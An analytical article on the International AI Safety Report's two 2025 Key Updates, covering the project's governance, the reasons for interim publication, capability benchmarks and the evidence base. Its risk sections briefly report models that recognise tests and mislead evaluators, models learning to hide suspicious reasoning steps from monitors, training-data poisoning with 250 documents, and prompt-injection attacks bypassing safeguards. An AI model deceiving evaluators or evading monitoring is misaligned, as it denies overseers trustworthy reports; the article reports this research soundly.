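# The 2025 Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

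## The Report and its two Key Updates

The International AI Safety Report ("the Report") is a recurring review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can reduce those risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. About 30 governments, the European Union (EU), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN) nominate experts to advise him. The project has so far produced two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. In October and November 2025 it also produced two much shorter reports, the Key Updates, because its organisers judged that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly publication.

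Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate project that released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

### The mandate and the rules

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2 November 2023), the summit's chair announced that the countries present had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. The project's name changed from "State of the Science" to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in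 2024. Bengio (2025) is titled *International AI Safety Report* and keeps the 2024 name only as a subtitle.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), dated 1 February, briefly lists the founding principles and procedures for the International AI Safety Report. In the accompanying press release, the government credited the example of bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. Under the rules, the writers synthesise existing research. Because the field moves quickly, they may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, but only if it is of high quality. They must state where experts agree and, where experts disagree, explain why and present the debate objectively. They make no policy recommendations.

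The Report is barred from making recommendations, so it can state that attackers often get past a particular safeguard but cannot tell a government to require a better one. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their intended reader as a policymaker in an "evidence dilemma". If she acts too early, she may lock in measures that do not work, and if she waits for conclusive data, she may leave society exposed. The Report tries to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and where the gaps are, and it leaves the decision to her. Neutrality probably also makes it easier for governments with very different approaches to AI, such as those of China and the EU's member states, to nominate people to the same advisory panel.

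### Who does what

The 2024 rules give Bengio, as Chair, final authority over a report's scope, the membership of its writing group and its content, including the final wording. The writers are independent experts, mostly from universities and research institutes. The Key Updates had a smaller writing team than the second full edition. The Chair also appoints leading researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as Senior Advisers to the writers.

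Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, updated in July 2025, lists representatives from the 30 nations that the UK invited to Bletchley and from the UN, the OECD and the EU. Members advise the Chair on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. They include working scientists and public officials. For the first full edition, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Canada nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer.

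Under the 2024 rules, the Panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, and the Chair and the Secretariat try to bring its members to consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides. Members who still object after seeing a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Formally, though, these procedures applied only to the two versions of the first report, and the rulebook called for a review before any further ones. The Panel's part in the Key Updates is described much more briefly. *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) states that the Panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach.

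In PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the organisers described the Report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". Backing means that governments support the work and nominate advisers, but they do not sign off the text. A disclaimer in each Key Update separates it from their views and from the personal views of the Chair. The "over 30" includes organisations as well as countries. For the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the figure as 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States is not on that edition's list.

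The Secretariat runs the process by recruiting writers, convening the Panel and collating its comments. Its staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The UK agreed to provide the Secretariat until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home for it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The UK government also owns the copyright, and it published both Key Updates as numbered items in its own research series. The administration is therefore largely British, although the advice is international. The UK government, which commissioned the report, states that neither industry nor any government influenced the content of the first full edition. Outsiders cannot fully verify this, although the contributor lists show who took part.

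### The publications

Five publications have appeared under the mandate.

| Date | Title | Kind and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI: Interim Report* | Interim version of the first full edition | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI; technical methods for assessing and reducing the risks |
| 29 January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | First full edition | The same questions, at full scope |
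| 15 October 2025 | *First Key Update: Capabilities and Risk Implications* | Key Update, 32 pages | Advances in capabilities since January 2025 and what they mean for selected risks |
| 25 November 2025 | *Second Key Update: Technical Safeguards and Risk Management* | Key Update, 28 pages | Methods for making AI reliable and resistant to misuse; company and government frameworks for managing risk |
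| 3 February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Second full edition, 156 pages before the references | Capabilities, "emerging risks" at the frontier of those capabilities, and risk management |

The full editions are timed to international AI summits. The UK government presented its interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition went to the Paris summit in February 2025. The organisers released the second on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The two Key Updates came out between summits, less than six weeks apart (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025).

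Together, the two Key Updates address the three questions of the first full edition: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The First Key Update deals with capabilities and risks, and the Second with ways of reducing risk. The First limits its coverage of risks to areas where the writers saw substantial new evidence: biological weapons, cyber attack and defence, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes four layers of defence against harm but covers only three. It leaves the fourth, societal resilience (the capacity of a society to absorb harms and recover from them), to the 2026 edition, which has a section on it.

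Like the Key Updates, the interim report of May 2024 came out before a full edition, but it was an early version of that edition. The 2024 rules planned the first report in "two iterations", with the interim report due in the second quarter of 2024 and a second iteration building on it in the fourth. In his foreword to the interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Bengio called it "only the beginning of a journey" and invited feedback. The second iteration, about a month behind schedule, became the first full edition and replaced the interim report.

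A Key Update supplements a finished edition of the Report and is not a draft, so readers still need that edition for every subject the update leaves out. Even institutions close to the project have confused updates with drafts. *Second key update to the AI Safety Report*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), where Germany's nominee to the 2025 Panel works, calls the Second Key Update the "second interim report". *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, more accurately calls it the "second of 2 key updates" since January 2025.

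The year in a citation can also be misleading, because the first full edition and both Key Updates date from 2025 and share the series title. The 2026 edition uses "the 2025 Report" to mean only the first full edition, published in January.

### Terms the Key Updates rely on

*General-purpose AI* means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A familiar example is a chatbot that can write text, interpret images and produce computer code. A program that only plays chess is not general-purpose AI, no matter how well it plays.

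A *reasoning model* generates a chain of intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Earlier language models answered immediately by predicting the most likely continuation of the text. To make a reasoning model, developers follow the initial training with a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for solving problems correctly. The resulting model uses more computing power on each question, which helps most on complex ones. The First Key Update cautions that "reasoning" describes an observable change in how models process information and does not imply that they are conscious or think as people do.

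A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, usually by the share of problems each system solves. If some of the problems end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may partly reflect memorization. Even without contamination, benchmark problems are tidier than those in most real work.

Two benchmarks are prominent in the First Key Update. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of more than 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote on over 100 subjects. As one of the known shortcomings of current evaluations, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. *SWE-bench Verified* measures the percentage of real, small to medium-sized software engineering problems that a system solves.

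A *time horizon* expresses an AI system's ability as a task length. Researchers time how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then find the task length at which the system succeeds at a chosen rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are the person's working time, not how long the system can work without a break. A system's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon because systems fail more often on longer tasks.

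In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the leading systems could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person over two hours. In the February 2026 edition, they wrote that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The systems had not got worse in between, and "reliably" almost certainly refers to a success rate above 50%.

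A report's *evidence cutoff*, the date after which no new results are added, always falls before publication because drafting, review and editing take time. The first full edition was finalised in late 2024, and the UK government published it on 29 January 2025. By the time the First Key Update appeared that October, the newest evidence in the full edition was more than nine months old.

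## The organisers' reasons for publishing between editions

### The Chair's note of January 2025

New evidence emerged after the writers finished the text of the first full edition on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, the AI company OpenAI shared early test results for o3, a new model it had not yet released. On several of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, o3 did much better than any earlier model, and on some it beat many human experts.

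Bengio and colleagues left the text unchanged and put a two-page "Chair's note" before the key findings, with a chart of benchmark scores from June 2023 to December 2024. Bengio wrote the note partly in the first person, and he admitted that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as a sign that progress might stay fast or even speed up, because developers could get better answers by giving a model more computing power for each problem. That makes a model expensive to use, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released, as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down.

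Bengio then told readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote the risk assessments. He said the o3 results might matter for areas such as cyber attacks, the labour market and loss of control over AI systems, but he revised none of the assessments. He had little evidence for revising them, since the public knew nothing yet about how o3 performed outside tests. He called evidence on the safety implications an urgent priority for research in "the coming weeks and months".

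The Chair can add a note like this at the last moment with little work. It lets readers know that the text is out of date, but not which parts to distrust. It can also cover only results that arrive before publication day, so the organisers needed another way to report later ones.

### The stated reason

In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), Bengio wrote that AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes can come within months, sometimes weeks. He described Key Updates as shorter, focused reports on the most important developments between full editions. The first would cover only the areas that had changed most since January.

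The Chair's office gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, in the press release that PR Newswire distributed that day. The release also contained an example of the problem. After quoting the update's figure for performance on a set of software engineering tasks, the organisers added in brackets that the score had risen since they finalised the text. Bengio gave a further reason in the release, saying the update would serve as a "bridge" to the full report due before the AI Impact Summit in India in early 2026.

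When the Second Key Update appeared in November, the organisers repeated the sentence about pace in their release, which PR Newswire also carried. Bengio again described the updates as information for decision-makers before the second full edition.

The three statements came from one office within six weeks, so they count as one piece of evidence. They show what the organisers wanted governments to understand about the format, and critics can hold the organisers to them, but they are much weaker evidence about motive. Anyone introducing a new publication will talk about what readers need and probably leave out staffing, money and the wish to stay visible. The organisers did have some reason to want the project to stay visible. In January 2025 the UK government had confirmed Bengio as Chair only for that year, and the Secretariat's home was also provisional. There is no evidence that this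 influenced anyone, but the organisers would have written the same statements if it had.

### The argument in Transformer

The fullest version of the organisers' case is an opinion piece in Transformer, an online publication about AI, which came out on the same day as the First Key Update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, start from the foreword's premise and promise that the update keeps the full edition's standards and expert input. (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of both updates and of the 2026 edition.)

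The organisers also argue, though not in the foreword or the press releases, that people who adjust quickly to new AI capabilities find it hard to judge how fast those capabilities are growing. In January, they write, reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them every day and hardly noticed, and abilities that would have startled people a year earlier had become "footnotes in product updates". This is a better argument for publishing between editions than the claim about speed alone, because even an official who read AI news every morning could lose sight of where things had stood in January.

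They then review capabilities, mostly in fields where answers are easy to check. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical problems that take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% at the start of the year to about 25%. They stress that developers achieved such gains largely without larger training runs. From this they infer that more clever techniques are still to be found, that progress is more likely to continue than to level off, and perhaps that institutions need to "brace for impact".

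That inference is loose, because one productive technique in one year is little evidence of how many others remain to be found. The First Key Update, written by the same people, was more careful. It said that the initial training stage remains important and that the four models with the largest training runs yet all came out in 2025. "Brace for impact" is also closer to advice than anything the Report's rules would allow in a full edition.

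The three authors concede that developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that carry over badly to real work, that workers need time to fit new tools into their routines, and that researchers need time to collect data on the effects. They still see growing evidence of real-world impact, most clearly in programming, but they note that effects on the labour market as a whole are limited and that results on realistic workplace tests are poor.

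If evidence about AI's effects arrives slowly, a report written nine months after the last one will mostly contain new test scores and company announcements, with less new evidence about jobs or actual harm. Publishing more often is therefore more useful for tracking capabilities than for tracking consequences, which policymakers presumably care about more.

The authors argue that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. A model that can help a biologist fix a failed experiment could also help someone trying to make a weapon, and a model that finds software flaws can help people patch or exploit them. They add that some models can now tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which may make it harder to monitor them with confidence. They expect new capabilities to keep drawing attention and then fading into the background over the following year, and they close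 by asking whether society's capacity to evaluate and govern these systems will keep pace.

The authors never compare the Key Updates with other ways of keeping readers current, such as a continuously revised web page or an earlier second full edition. The op-ed makes a fair case that policymakers needed something newer than the January text, but the choice of two short reports, both in the autumn, needs more explanation.

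### What changed between January and October 2025

The claim about pace can be checked against events outside the organisers' control. At the time of the Chair's note, o3 was unreleased and R1 was days or weeks old. By October, according to the op-ed, the developers of all the major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning. Several models had reached gold-medal level in July on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. An official who opened the January edition that summer would have found a two-page warning at the front, followed by a main text that predated nearly all of this.

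Three companies also changed how they released their models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Opus with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. These combine tighter internal security, to prevent theft of the model, with restrictions meant to stop people using it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold at which its own policy requires these protections, but applied them because it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 under its "High capability" safeguards for a similar reason. It lacked definitive evidence that either could help a novice make a biological weapon, but could not rule it out.

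Google DeepMind's decision was slightly different. It concluded that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had enough technical knowledge to count as an early warning sign, and so it added mitigations. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes all three decisions as cases where testing before release could not rule out that a model would help with biological weapons.

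These decisions are the strongest support for the organisers' reason. A regulator would want to know that three leading developers had tightened their safeguards because of doubts alone, and without an update she would have had to wait for the February 2026 Report to read about it. However, the facts come from the companies' accounts of their own tests, and writing an update in a few months leaves little time to check them.

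Other areas barely changed. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues reported that overall figures for jobs and wages had changed little, and they called the evidence on biological weapons limited and contested. A yearly report was therefore still frequent enough for some subjects, and the January edition remained adequate on them, which is a point in favour of a short, selective format for the updates.

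### The summit calendar and the planning phase

Fast progress makes a long gap between editions a problem for readers. The gap is long because the organisers time full editions to the international AI summits, which governments had been spacing further apart: six months from Bletchley to Seoul, nearly nine from Seoul to Paris, then a year from Paris to India. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the dates of the Indian summit as 19–20 February 2026 in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). If the second edition were timed to that summit, readers would have to rely on the January 2025 text for just over a year.

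The founding rules did not require a yearly report, because the UK government left open what would follow the first one. The "yearly publication" that could not keep pace was therefore largely a result of when the summits were held. If the governments had met in India in October 2025, the organisers would presumably have published a full edition that month, and a Key Update would have had little purpose. Bengio's word "bridge" fits this reading well.

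The organisers' explanation combines the yearly schedule with the pace of change in AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change leaves several years between its full assessments, so a one-year gap does not by itself oblige a scientific body to publish anything in between. The gap becomes a problem when the subject changes a great deal within the year, as AI did in 2025.

The first update came out in mid-October and the second in late November, ten weeks before the new edition. An update meant to help readers midway through a long gap would have come out around July or August, so neither half of the organisers' reasoning explains the dates.

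The project probably waited until mid-October because it was still assembling its next team. The contributors' page of the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists two advisers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, whom the project appointed for a "planning phase" from February to July 2025. They had been the lead writer and the scientific lead of the first full edition, and from July they stayed on as consultants. On 4 July, the UK government was still waiting for Australia and the Philippines to nominate members of the Expert Advisory Panel. Mid-October was about three months after the planning phase ended, which may be roughly how long a new team needed to draft a text and take it through review. The organisers have not given this explanation themselves, and it is inferred from the order of the dates.

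The subject of the Second Key Update also suggests that it was published on a schedule. In the foreword, Bengio mentioned "a rapidly changing environment" in passing, but he did not repeat the argument that a yearly report is too slow, and he named no event that called for a new update. He introduced the topic, which is how researchers, companies and governments approach risk management, and said that progress had been real and that gaps remained. The introduction does connect the subject to recent events, saying that advances in capabilities had given work on risk management new significance. Its example is the three companies' extra safeguards, which the First Key Update had already covered in October.

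The Report's three standing questions better explain the choice of subject. The First Key Update had covered two of them, which left the question of how to reduce the risks. Bengio was already writing of "Key Updates" in the plural in October, so the organisers had probably planned at least two and divided the Report's usual topics between them. Such a plan is a little inconsistent with the foreword, which describes changes that happen within weeks and might lead a reader to expect an update whenever something important occurred.

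Publishing between editions may have had a practical advantage too. Clare and Prunkl were also lead writers of the 2026 edition, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, so the team must have needed to do much of the reading for the Key Updates anyway. If so, the updates took relatively little extra work, and their late dates make more sense, since the writers would have had material ready to share by the autumn.

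### Who decided, and when

No known public announcement of the format predates 15 October 2025. In the 2024 rules, the UK government asked the Secretariat to explore options for reports beyond that year and hoped to announce a plan before the first full edition came out. The plan it announced in January 2025 dealt with the Secretariat and the Chair. The government said that discussions at the UN and among national AI safety institutes, along with other consultations, would inform what came next. In his foreword to the first full edition, Bengio mentioned "future publications" but did not describe any.

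Six months later, the UK government still mentioned only a "second publication" that would build on the first, on a notice page about the Panel last updated on 4 July 2025. This is weak evidence that the Key Updates were not yet planned, because the page's log for that day records only a change to the list of members, and officials may not have reviewed the rest. The government later added a notice to its page for the 2025 edition that "updates and future reports" would appear on the Report's own website. The notice is undated, and "updates" could simply mean corrections.

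There is also no public record of who made the decision. In both press releases the organisers used the passive ("have been introduced", then "were introduced") and named nobody. DFKI, whose chief executive, Antonio Krüger, represents Germany on the Panel, comes closest to an answer. It credits "the committee behind" the Report, which could mean the Panel, the writing team or the whole project. The 2024 rules do not settle the question because they contain no provision for anything between editions.

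Bengio and the Secretariat most likely settled on the format while planning the rest of the second edition. If so, they decided by July 2025, and that month's Olympiad results, which the organisers later placed among the main advances of the year, probably played no part. They would have been acting on what they had learned from o3 and R1, and expecting more such results before the next summit.

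## What the two updates reported, and on what evidence

### Where the gains came from

The First Key Update's main finding, reported in October, was that many of the year's biggest gains had come from giving models more computing power for each question and from new methods in the later stage of training. Earlier advances had come mainly from building larger models. The finding supports what Bengio had inferred from o3 in the Chair's note.

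Developers had used reinforcement learning for years, mostly to make models follow instructions and converse naturally. For reasoning models, they instead reward correct solutions, which improves problem-solving without a large new training dataset. Leading models in 2025 typically combined this training with extra computing power for each answer, which also let them try several approaches. Improvements in the initial stage of training had also let models process longer documents and conversations.

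Most of the evidence for these gains is test scores. As of August 2025, the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, while models released in early 2024 had answered less than 5%. The models that reached gold-medal level at the July Olympiad solved five of its six problems under competition-like conditions. On SWE-bench Verified, the best systems solved almost none of the problems in early 2024, about 40% late that year, and over 60% by the time of the update.

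The leading systems' 50% time horizon on a set of software engineering and reasoning tasks rose from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which is nearly three doublings, or one every four to five months. METR, the research organisation that makes these measurements, found signs of similar trends in tasks such as driving a car or using a computer through its screen. The update also reports this, but notes that AI systems do worse at such tasks and that the evidence is weaker.

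### Test scores and ordinary work

The writers qualify nearly all of these figures. Their most specific concern is that test questions may have leaked into training data. They cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which up to 35% of models' text matched the benchmark's problems word for word, against 18% for similar tasks from other coding tests. They take this as a sign that the models had memorised some of the questions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test designed to prevent such leaks, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools.

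The reservation about Humanity's Last Exam is easy to miss because FutureHouse's estimate of wrong answers in the exam appears only in the title of a reference, cited for the remark that evaluation practices have "known shortcomings".

The Key Updates also describe a dispute about whether reasoning models reason or only match patterns. One study found that the models could not solve problems above a certain level of complexity, even with enough computing power. In another, scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Most tests are in English only, so they may overstate what the models can do in other languages.

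Scores are much lower on tasks that resemble a job. In customer service simulations that experts judged realistic in 90% of cases, the best AI agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. In a simulated software firm, they completed 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails. On open-ended web tasks like planning a trip, the best model succeeded 12% of the time. The update attributes part of the gap to the fact that current systems don't learn how an office works over time, as a human colleague does.

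Research on software developers, who have taken up AI faster than most workers, is mixed. In a survey by Stack Overflow, an online forum for programmers, 51% of professional developers reported using AI tools daily, and 47% distrusted them somewhat or highly. Experiments at several large companies found that developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and the least experienced gained most. In a smaller controlled study, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They were working on large codebases they already knew well, which the writers think may explain the difference. The smaller study also used newer tools, from early 2025, while the paper on the large experiments dates from 2024.

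Some of the other caveats rest on studies older than the scores they qualify. The study with the 65% drop and one that found AI-written code at least three times slower than human-written code both date from 2024, while the August 2025 scores came from newer models. Part of the gap between test results and ordinary work may therefore come from the difference between model generations, and the update does not separate that part from the rest.

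Scientists were also using AI more. An analysis of 15 million biomedical abstracts found that at least 13.5% of those from 2024 had stylistic marks of AI use, with up to 40% in some disciplines. The analysis covered only writing, so it provides little evidence about whether AI improved the research. Other researchers evaluated a system built to do research on its own and found shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and some invented results.

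### What the First Key Update reported about risks

The risk findings are more tentative than the capability findings. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind based their extra safeguards on their own inconclusive tests. Bengio and colleagues also cite some outside evidence, including a study in which language models did better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But many studies of biological risk lack peer review or independent replication, and researchers disagree about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

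The evidence on cyber security is firmer, but it shows AI helping both attackers and defenders, and the writers do not predict which side will gain more. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered it almost certain that AI would make cyber offence more effective by 2027. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, but an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender has a chance to notice it at each one. As of October 2025, AI systems were still weak at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance.

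Overall employment and wages had barely moved, but one study found a possible decline in employment among young workers in occupations that use AI heavily, and another found falling demand for work such as translation.

AI companions, which people talk to as a friend or partner, were a growing concern. Some services report tens of millions of active users. Studies suggest that companions can reduce loneliness, but researchers have also raised concerns about emotional dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs, and there are reported cases of self-harm. The Key Updates describe the risks as underexplored.

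The most cautious finding is that some models recognise when they are being tested. It rests on a "small number" of studies, mostly in laboratories, in which models gave answers that could mislead evaluators. Developers hoped to notice such behaviour by reading the steps that reasoning models write out, but experiments showed that these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. According to the Key Updates, nobody knows how likely any of this is in actual use.

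### What the Second Key Update reported

The Second Key Update mainly covers technical safeguards and institutional frameworks. The technical safeguards apply when developers train a model, when they put it into a product, and when they monitor its use afterwards. The institutional frameworks are company policies, government codes and reporting schemes. Every technical safeguard has gaps, so developers use several at once, and one may stop what another lets through. The update calls this approach defence-in-depth.

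During training, developers can remove harmful material from the data, reward the model for answers that people rate highly, or teach it to refuse harmful requests by exposing it to attacks. All of these help, but each has a weakness. Removing material seems to work better for preventing complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than simple ones, such as writing offensive text, and the datasets are too large to clean completely. People's ratings are sometimes inconsistent or wrong. Attackers keep finding new ways past the refusals. In one study, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to change a model's answers to particular prompts, whatever the model's size. The update cites this and similar work as evidence that attacking may be getting easier relative to defending.

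Once a model is in a product, developers can monitor users' requests, the model's internal activity, its reasoning steps and its answers. Monitoring prevents many harms, but if developers train a model on what they see in its reasoning steps, it may learn to hide the suspicious steps and still misbehave. Watermarks and similar marks can help people trace AI-generated content, but fairly simple editing can remove or forge them.

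The Second Key Update reports evidence on prompt injection, an attack in which someone gives an AI system inputs designed to get round its safeguards. A public competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks. For models released between April 2024 and July 2025, success rates fell slightly over time, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

The ten attempts matter a great deal. If each attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, independent of the others, then a 50% chance of at least one success in ten means

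$$1-(1-p)^{10}=0.5,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 7%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Still, a developer could describe the same model as resisting 93% of attacks or as failing half the time, depending on how many attempts it counts.

Bengio and colleagues write in the Highlights that "tests show" sophisticated attackers bypassing safeguards around half the time. In the body, they state that the rates behind this claim come from AI developers and concern prompt injection. A reader of the Highlights alone might think independent testers had measured safeguards of every kind.

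The writers also report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are less than a year behind the best closed models, and that the gap has narrowed. This matters for safety because the original developer cannot control or monitor a downloaded model. The writers use the present tense but cite a 2024 report by the research organisation Epoch AI and Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, so the claim probably describes the models of 2024 better than those of November 2025.

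The main figure in the part on institutions is METR's count of at least 12 companies that had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a policy on how the company will test and control its most capable models. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to the Highlights, the number more than doubled in 2025, and according to the body, over half the frameworks date from that year. These claims are equivalent, since if over half of the 12 frameworks date from 2025, at most five companies had one before.

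The writers give several reasons why a rising number of frameworks is weak evidence of lower risk. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. The frameworks also lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Some developers now borrow a method from fields such as aviation and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The OECD looked at 20 organisations that report on their risk management under a G7 scheme and found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice.

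The update also lists measures by governments and international bodies: the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, the G7 scheme, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a South Korean law. It describes them as too early to judge because most were new in 2025.

### The reference lists

Much of this evidence comes from the companies whose products the Report assesses. An asterisk marks a reference that an AI company published, or a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) with at least half its authors working for a for-profit AI company. The table compares the reference lists in the two updates with those that Bengio and colleagues compiled for the full January 2025 and February 2026 editions. The "latest year" is the year in which the writers did most of their work on each publication. For the full editions, the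 shares cover only the end of each list.

| Publication | References | From the latest year | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update | 168 | 135 from 2025 (80%) | 44 (26%) |
| Second Key Update | 175 | 108 from 2025 (62%) | 40 (23%) |
| January 2025 edition | 1,366 | 21 of the last 60 from 2024 (35%) | 9 of the last 60 (15%) |
| February 2026 edition | 1,451 | 20 of the last 67 from 2025 (30%) | 8 of the last 67 (12%) |

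Together, the two updates have about a quarter as many references as a full edition. Their sources seem newer and more often come from companies, but the comparison is rough. References are numbered in order of first citation, so the end of each list reflects the last topics covered. In the full editions, those topics were privacy methods (January 2025) and societal resilience (2026), and researchers in those areas probably rely more on older work and less on company papers than researchers who study the latest models. The Second Key Update has a smaller share of 2025 sources than the First, perhaps because older safeguards remain in use while older test scores quickly become less relevant.

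More than half of the references in the Second Key Update are preprints, as are about two in five in the First. The Report's rules allow high-quality preprints, which are hard to avoid in a report on the previous ten months because peer review can take that long.

Company sources are unevenly spread. In the First Key Update's section on biological risk, 9 of the 16 sources have the asterisk that marks company work, including all five cited for the central claim that AI can provide information relevant to making biological weapons. In the section on the labour market, 1 of the 11 sources has an asterisk. The reports of criminal and state-linked groups using AI for cyber attacks come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Outsiders can study wages, but only a company can see what its users ask for or test a model before release. The evidence is therefore hardest to check independently for the risks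 that worry governments most.

The asterisks are also a little unreliable. In the First Key Update, three items from Google and Anthropic lack one although they come from the companies' own websites. Adding the missing asterisks would raise the share of items with asterisks from 26% to 28%. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has an asterisk in the First Key Update, which cites the company's preprint, but not in the Second, which cites the version in the journal *Nature*. DeepSeek did the research in both cases, although peer review is a good reason to trust the published version more. A reader who counts asterisks to measure company influence will therefore underestimate it.

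The Second Key Update also contains some citation errors. The reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 leads to a Californian law, SB 53, so readers have to find the framework themselves. The source given for a statement about what company frameworks say on pausing development is a METR pilot study on forecasting the effects of faster AI research, which looks like another mistake. These errors do not change any finding, and the January 2025 edition has some too, such as listing the same paper twice.

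### One figure from its source to the Highlights

The First Key Update reports in its Highlights that the best models solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the organisers repeated the claim in their press release.

The figure has three references. One, by Jimenez and colleagues, introduced the original SWE-bench in 2023, so it cannot contain scores from 2025. The other two are web pages where Epoch AI publishes benchmark results, so the figure is based on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI updates these pages, so later readers will find newer scores than the writers saw.

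The writers charted the data, showing the best score rising from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. In the accompanying text, they rounded the starting point to 40% and described the benchmark as a database of "small-to-medium sized" real-world problems. In the next paragraph, they warned about memorised questions and gave the 35% figure.

The Highlights give the same score but describe SWE-bench Verified as "a database of real-world software engineering tasks". They leave out the wording about size and the warning about memorised questions, both of which a reader would need to interpret the score. The next sentence does add that success rates on more realistic workplace tasks remain low, but someone who read only that page could still reasonably conclude that AI can do most of a programmer's work.

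### Different starting points in the op-ed

In their Transformer article of the same day, Bengio and colleagues described some of the same progress with different baselines. They wrote that scores on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from about 5% at the beginning of 2025 to about 25% some eight months later. The update measures the same rise from models released in early 2024, a span of about a year and a half. Both accounts can be true only if the best models made almost no progress on the exam during 2024.

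The op-ed and the update also give different figures for the time horizon, but both imply one doubling every four to five months. In the op-ed, the horizon grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August, about 1.6 doublings in seven months. In the update, it grew from 18 minutes over a full year. The choice of starting point therefore did not make progress look faster.

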